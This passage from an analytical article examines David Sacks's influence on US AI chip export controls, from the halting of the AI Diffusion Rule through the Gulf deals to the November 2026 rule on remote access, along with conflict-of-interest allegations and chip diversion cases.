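Sacks's representatives have not denied that he shaped chip policy. The New York Times had reported that he became close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the spring of 2025 and repeated Huang's ideas in White House meetings. The Atlantic quotes a letter in which Sacks's lawyers responded to the suggestion that he had adopted Huang's views. They said he had "independently arrived at his views on chip policy" by consulting and reading hundreds of experts. Nvidia said that its main contact on foreign chip sales was Lutnick.

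Sacks therefore probably argued inside the White House for ending the rule, and his opinion probably carried weight. The rule would probably have changed even without him, since in April officials were already planning to drop the tiers. It is harder to explain why they stopped enforcing the rule before they had a replacement. Sacks may have been the reason, but so may the deadline and the president's travel plans. None of these reports describes the meeting or the order that settled the matter.

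### Conflict-of-interest allegations

Sacks kept working as an investor while advising the president, and some officials thought it improper for him to help negotiate chip deals that could benefit his industry and his firm's backers. The New York Times found that he still held 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures. His ethics waiver lists only 11 of these as AI interests. It classifies the other 438 as stakes in software or hardware companies, although those companies advertise AI products or services.

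The newspaper argued that wider sales of Nvidia's chips would expand the AI industry and so help these investments. The Atlantic said Craft might one day seek money from the Emirates' sovereign wealth fund, but accepted that Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal itself.

The White House also said he had no such interest. It had given him two waivers in March 2025 and said he had sold or begun to sell over 99 percent of the holdings that might raise a concern. His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said government work had cost him money. According to TheWrap, Sacks wrote that "every time we would prove an accusation false, NYT pivoted to the next allegation."

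The number of stakes is a poor measure of the conflict, because hundreds of small holdings can be worth less than one large one. Sacks's public filings do not give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates on which he sold the others. It is also unclear whether more chip exports would have helped or hurt him financially. A bigger AI industry might have raised the value of Craft's companies, but if chips were scarce, more sales abroad would have left fewer for American start-ups.

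## What happened to chip controls after the rule was halted

BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and did not publish a replacement for 18 months. In the meantime, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments, starting with the two Gulf states that Sacks had talked about most.

### The Gulf agreements and the export program

President Trump announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. Reuters reported that the deal could let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The White House said that in return the country would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over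 five years.

Nvidia's newest chips at the time, the Blackwell generation, had at least twice the total processing performance of an H100. G42's share alone would therefore have been equivalent to more than 600,000 H100s over three years, while the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a national validated end user the equivalent of 320,000 by 2027.

The first licenses were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each authorization was equivalent to more than 70,000 H100s, which was above the AI Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country but well below the 270,000 that a national validated end user could have reached by the end of 2026. The companies may have received fewer chips than were authorized.

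These licenses came six months after the announcement because halting the AI Diffusion Rule left in place an older license requirement for the Gulf, which Sacks had complained about on *All-In*. Officials still had to approve the sales and could set conditions. The Trump administration asked for security assurances, as the Biden administration had planned to, and also for investment.

The policy closest to what Sacks wanted came in July 2025, when an executive order told Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data center equipment, models and applications, with government help to finance it. This put his ecosystem argument into practice. The program did not exempt anyone from export controls, so chip sales to a restricted country would still need a license.

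Sacks also signed the administration's AI Action Plan that month, with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The plan called for exports to allies, but it also recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. In Riyadh two months earlier, Sacks had played down the risk of chips ending up in such countries.

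### Older chips for China

On 15 January 2026, a year after publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS loosened its chip controls on China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would deny licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and introduced case-by-case review.

The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, with more and faster memory. A year earlier, BIS had planned to limit Poland to about 49,900 chips with that TPP. Now a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s.

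Sacks had supported keeping the most powerful chips from China, and the H200 was no longer one of Nvidia's best. He told Bloomberg in December 2025 that selling China older chips was meant to take market share from Huawei, but that Beijing seemed to be turning them down because it wanted its own chip industry. If so, his lock-in strategy could fail with a government that cares enough about independence to refuse American chips even when its own companies are short of computing power.

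### The replacement that BIS withdrew

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) on the regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News. In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS had said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and create a more streamlined framework for the secure use of American AI technology abroad. So although the May 2025 press release had announced the rescission of the whole rule, BIS was already planning to keep some of it.

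According to press reports, the draft would have required American permission to export AI chips to any country and required some foreign buyers to invest in the United States. It would have dropped the three tiers but kept the worldwide license requirement, which Sacks had called a "huge global regulatory regime". A cloud company in Norway, which needed only to sign a certification under the AI Diffusion Rule, might have faced more paperwork under the draft.

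*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March. The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations when Sacks left his post on 26 March, ten months after his announcement in Riyadh.

### Were Chinese companies abroad free to buy chips?

BIS had halted the rule without repealing it, so in the spring of 2026 lawyers and officials disagreed about which controls still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, such as the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud provider.

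Chinese-owned companies abroad had needed a license for advanced chips since November 2023, when controls that BIS had announced the month before took effect. The AI Diffusion Rule then required a license for every country, which made a separate requirement for these companies unnecessary, so BIS folded the older requirement into the new one.

When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, it was unclear whether the old one still applied. On a literal reading, the only license requirement that covered a sale to the Malaysian subsidiary was now part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had promised not to enforce. On the other reading, non-enforcement returned exporters to the controls of early January 2025, which included the requirement for Chinese-owned companies. The second reading fits better with what the administration wanted, since neither Sacks nor Commerce had ever proposed letting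 Chinese companies buy freely through subsidiaries, but the text better supports the first.

BIS chose the second reading in guidance dated 31 May 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that exporters still needed a license to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the buyer was in Singapore, Malaysia or the Emirates. The firm thought some companies might have assumed the pause was broader than it was. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes the guidance as a reminder that the older controls were still in force.

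In the guidance, BIS told exporters how it would act from then on. The guidance was less useful for judging sales made in the previous year, because an exporter could argue that the regulations and the May 2025 announcement, read together, had allowed those sales. Less than three weeks before the guidance, the Government Accountability Office had added to the confusion by finding that Commerce was treating the AI Diffusion Rule as though it no longer existed.

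Sacks had wanted the rule gone. Formally rescinding it could have restored the older text on the day the rescission took effect. The way the administration halted the rule instead left a gap that lasted until November, when BIS restored the older license requirements.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defense policy. BIS normally writes export controls itself. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone else.

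Part of the new rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The investment writer Gayed (2026) lists the rescinded provisions in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. His list includes the worldwide license requirement, the country caps, the small-order exception, the control on model weights, and the whole program of validated end users for data centers. If he is right about that program, BIS abolished a status it had created three months before the AI Diffusion Rule.

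Gayed calls this a repeal of the entire rule, but two parts survived, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. American controls also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, and the other, more important part extended those controls to shipments of such chips anywhere in the world. BIS therefore kept its authority over, for example, an Nvidia chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Brazil.

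BIS then added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the shipments.

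| Feature | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where advanced chips need a license | Worldwide, with exceptions for Tier 1 and small orders | Countries that needed one before 2025, plus five more |
| Limit on chips per country | About 49,900 H100s for licensed buyers in a Tier 2 country | None |
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100s a year without a license in Tiers 1 and 2 | No exception |
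| American companies abroad | With universal validated status, at most 7% of their computing power in one Tier 2 country | No such limit, and exempt from licenses in the five added countries |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Limits on renting enough to train a frontier model | License needed to supply a data center that rents them more than 12 million TPP |
| Weights of the most powerful closed models | License needed | No control |

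Most of the former Tier 2 now has close to what Sacks asked for. A cloud company in Chile or Poland can buy 50,000 H100s without a license or a cap, as long as it has no Chinese parent and does not rent too many of them to Chinese customers. American cloud companies can build data centers where they like.

Buyers in the five added countries are worse off in some ways. A Brazilian university could have used the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception to buy 500 H100s, but it now appears to need a license. The Gulf states, which Sacks had most wanted to help, are again subject to the license requirements that BIS introduced in 2023.

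Under the new rule, the administration also threatens foreign governments more openly. Stan reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. Singapore was reviewing the new controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Sacks had warned that treating partners as suspects would push them toward Huawei, but the administration was now officially describing five of them as unusually risky.

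The repeal also removed a condition that had worked in Sacks's favor by keeping validated end users from depending on Chinese AI chips.

### The control on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network. BIS confirmed this position in 2014.

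The new control works around that opinion by regulating the supply of the chips. A company needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and later decides to rent 2,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster explains that this change of use requires a license even though the chips stay in the same building.

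An H100 has a TPP of about 15,825, so the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is about 758 H100s. That is less than half of what one company could have bought each year under the old small-order exception.

The threshold is low by the standards of the largest models. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the point at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. But a useful model can take much less computation. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The same training would have taken about five months on 758 H800s.

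A Chinese company could also try to spread its rentals over several data centers. BIS anticipated this by adding together "linked" data centers, meaning those that share work and data as a single system. Sites without such links are counted separately. Using them would make a single large training run difficult, but a company could still run finished models for its customers.

The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. These systems use a lot of computing power, and some of the same chips can train language models, so a supplier will have to know who its customer is and what the customer runs on the chips.

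Gayed calculates that data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. Morrison Foerster calls some of what BIS wrote about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS had told companies for 17 years that providing remote computing power was outside its rules.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the new rule in a committee statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That was true of the newest chips, but BIS had been willing to consider H200 sales to China since January.

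### New evidence of diversion

The best-known diversion case of 2026 involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of selling Chinese customers remote access to chips. Stan reports that they also suspected it of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Renting out the chips was generally legal before November 2026, but sending them to China without a license was not. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), House Democrats asked for records of the government's investigation, and lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled it.

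Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and he testified to the Senate on 3 December. PBS News, in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), reported that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

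This is awkward for Sacks, who had argued that AI servers were too big to smuggle and easy to count. Huang had more reason than almost anyone to play down the problem, so his change of mind carries some weight. It does not show how many chips reached China, or whether any came from the kind of large, inspected data center Sacks had in mind. The suspicions about Megaspeed involve a different route, in which a company in a third country buys the chips openly and then passes them on.
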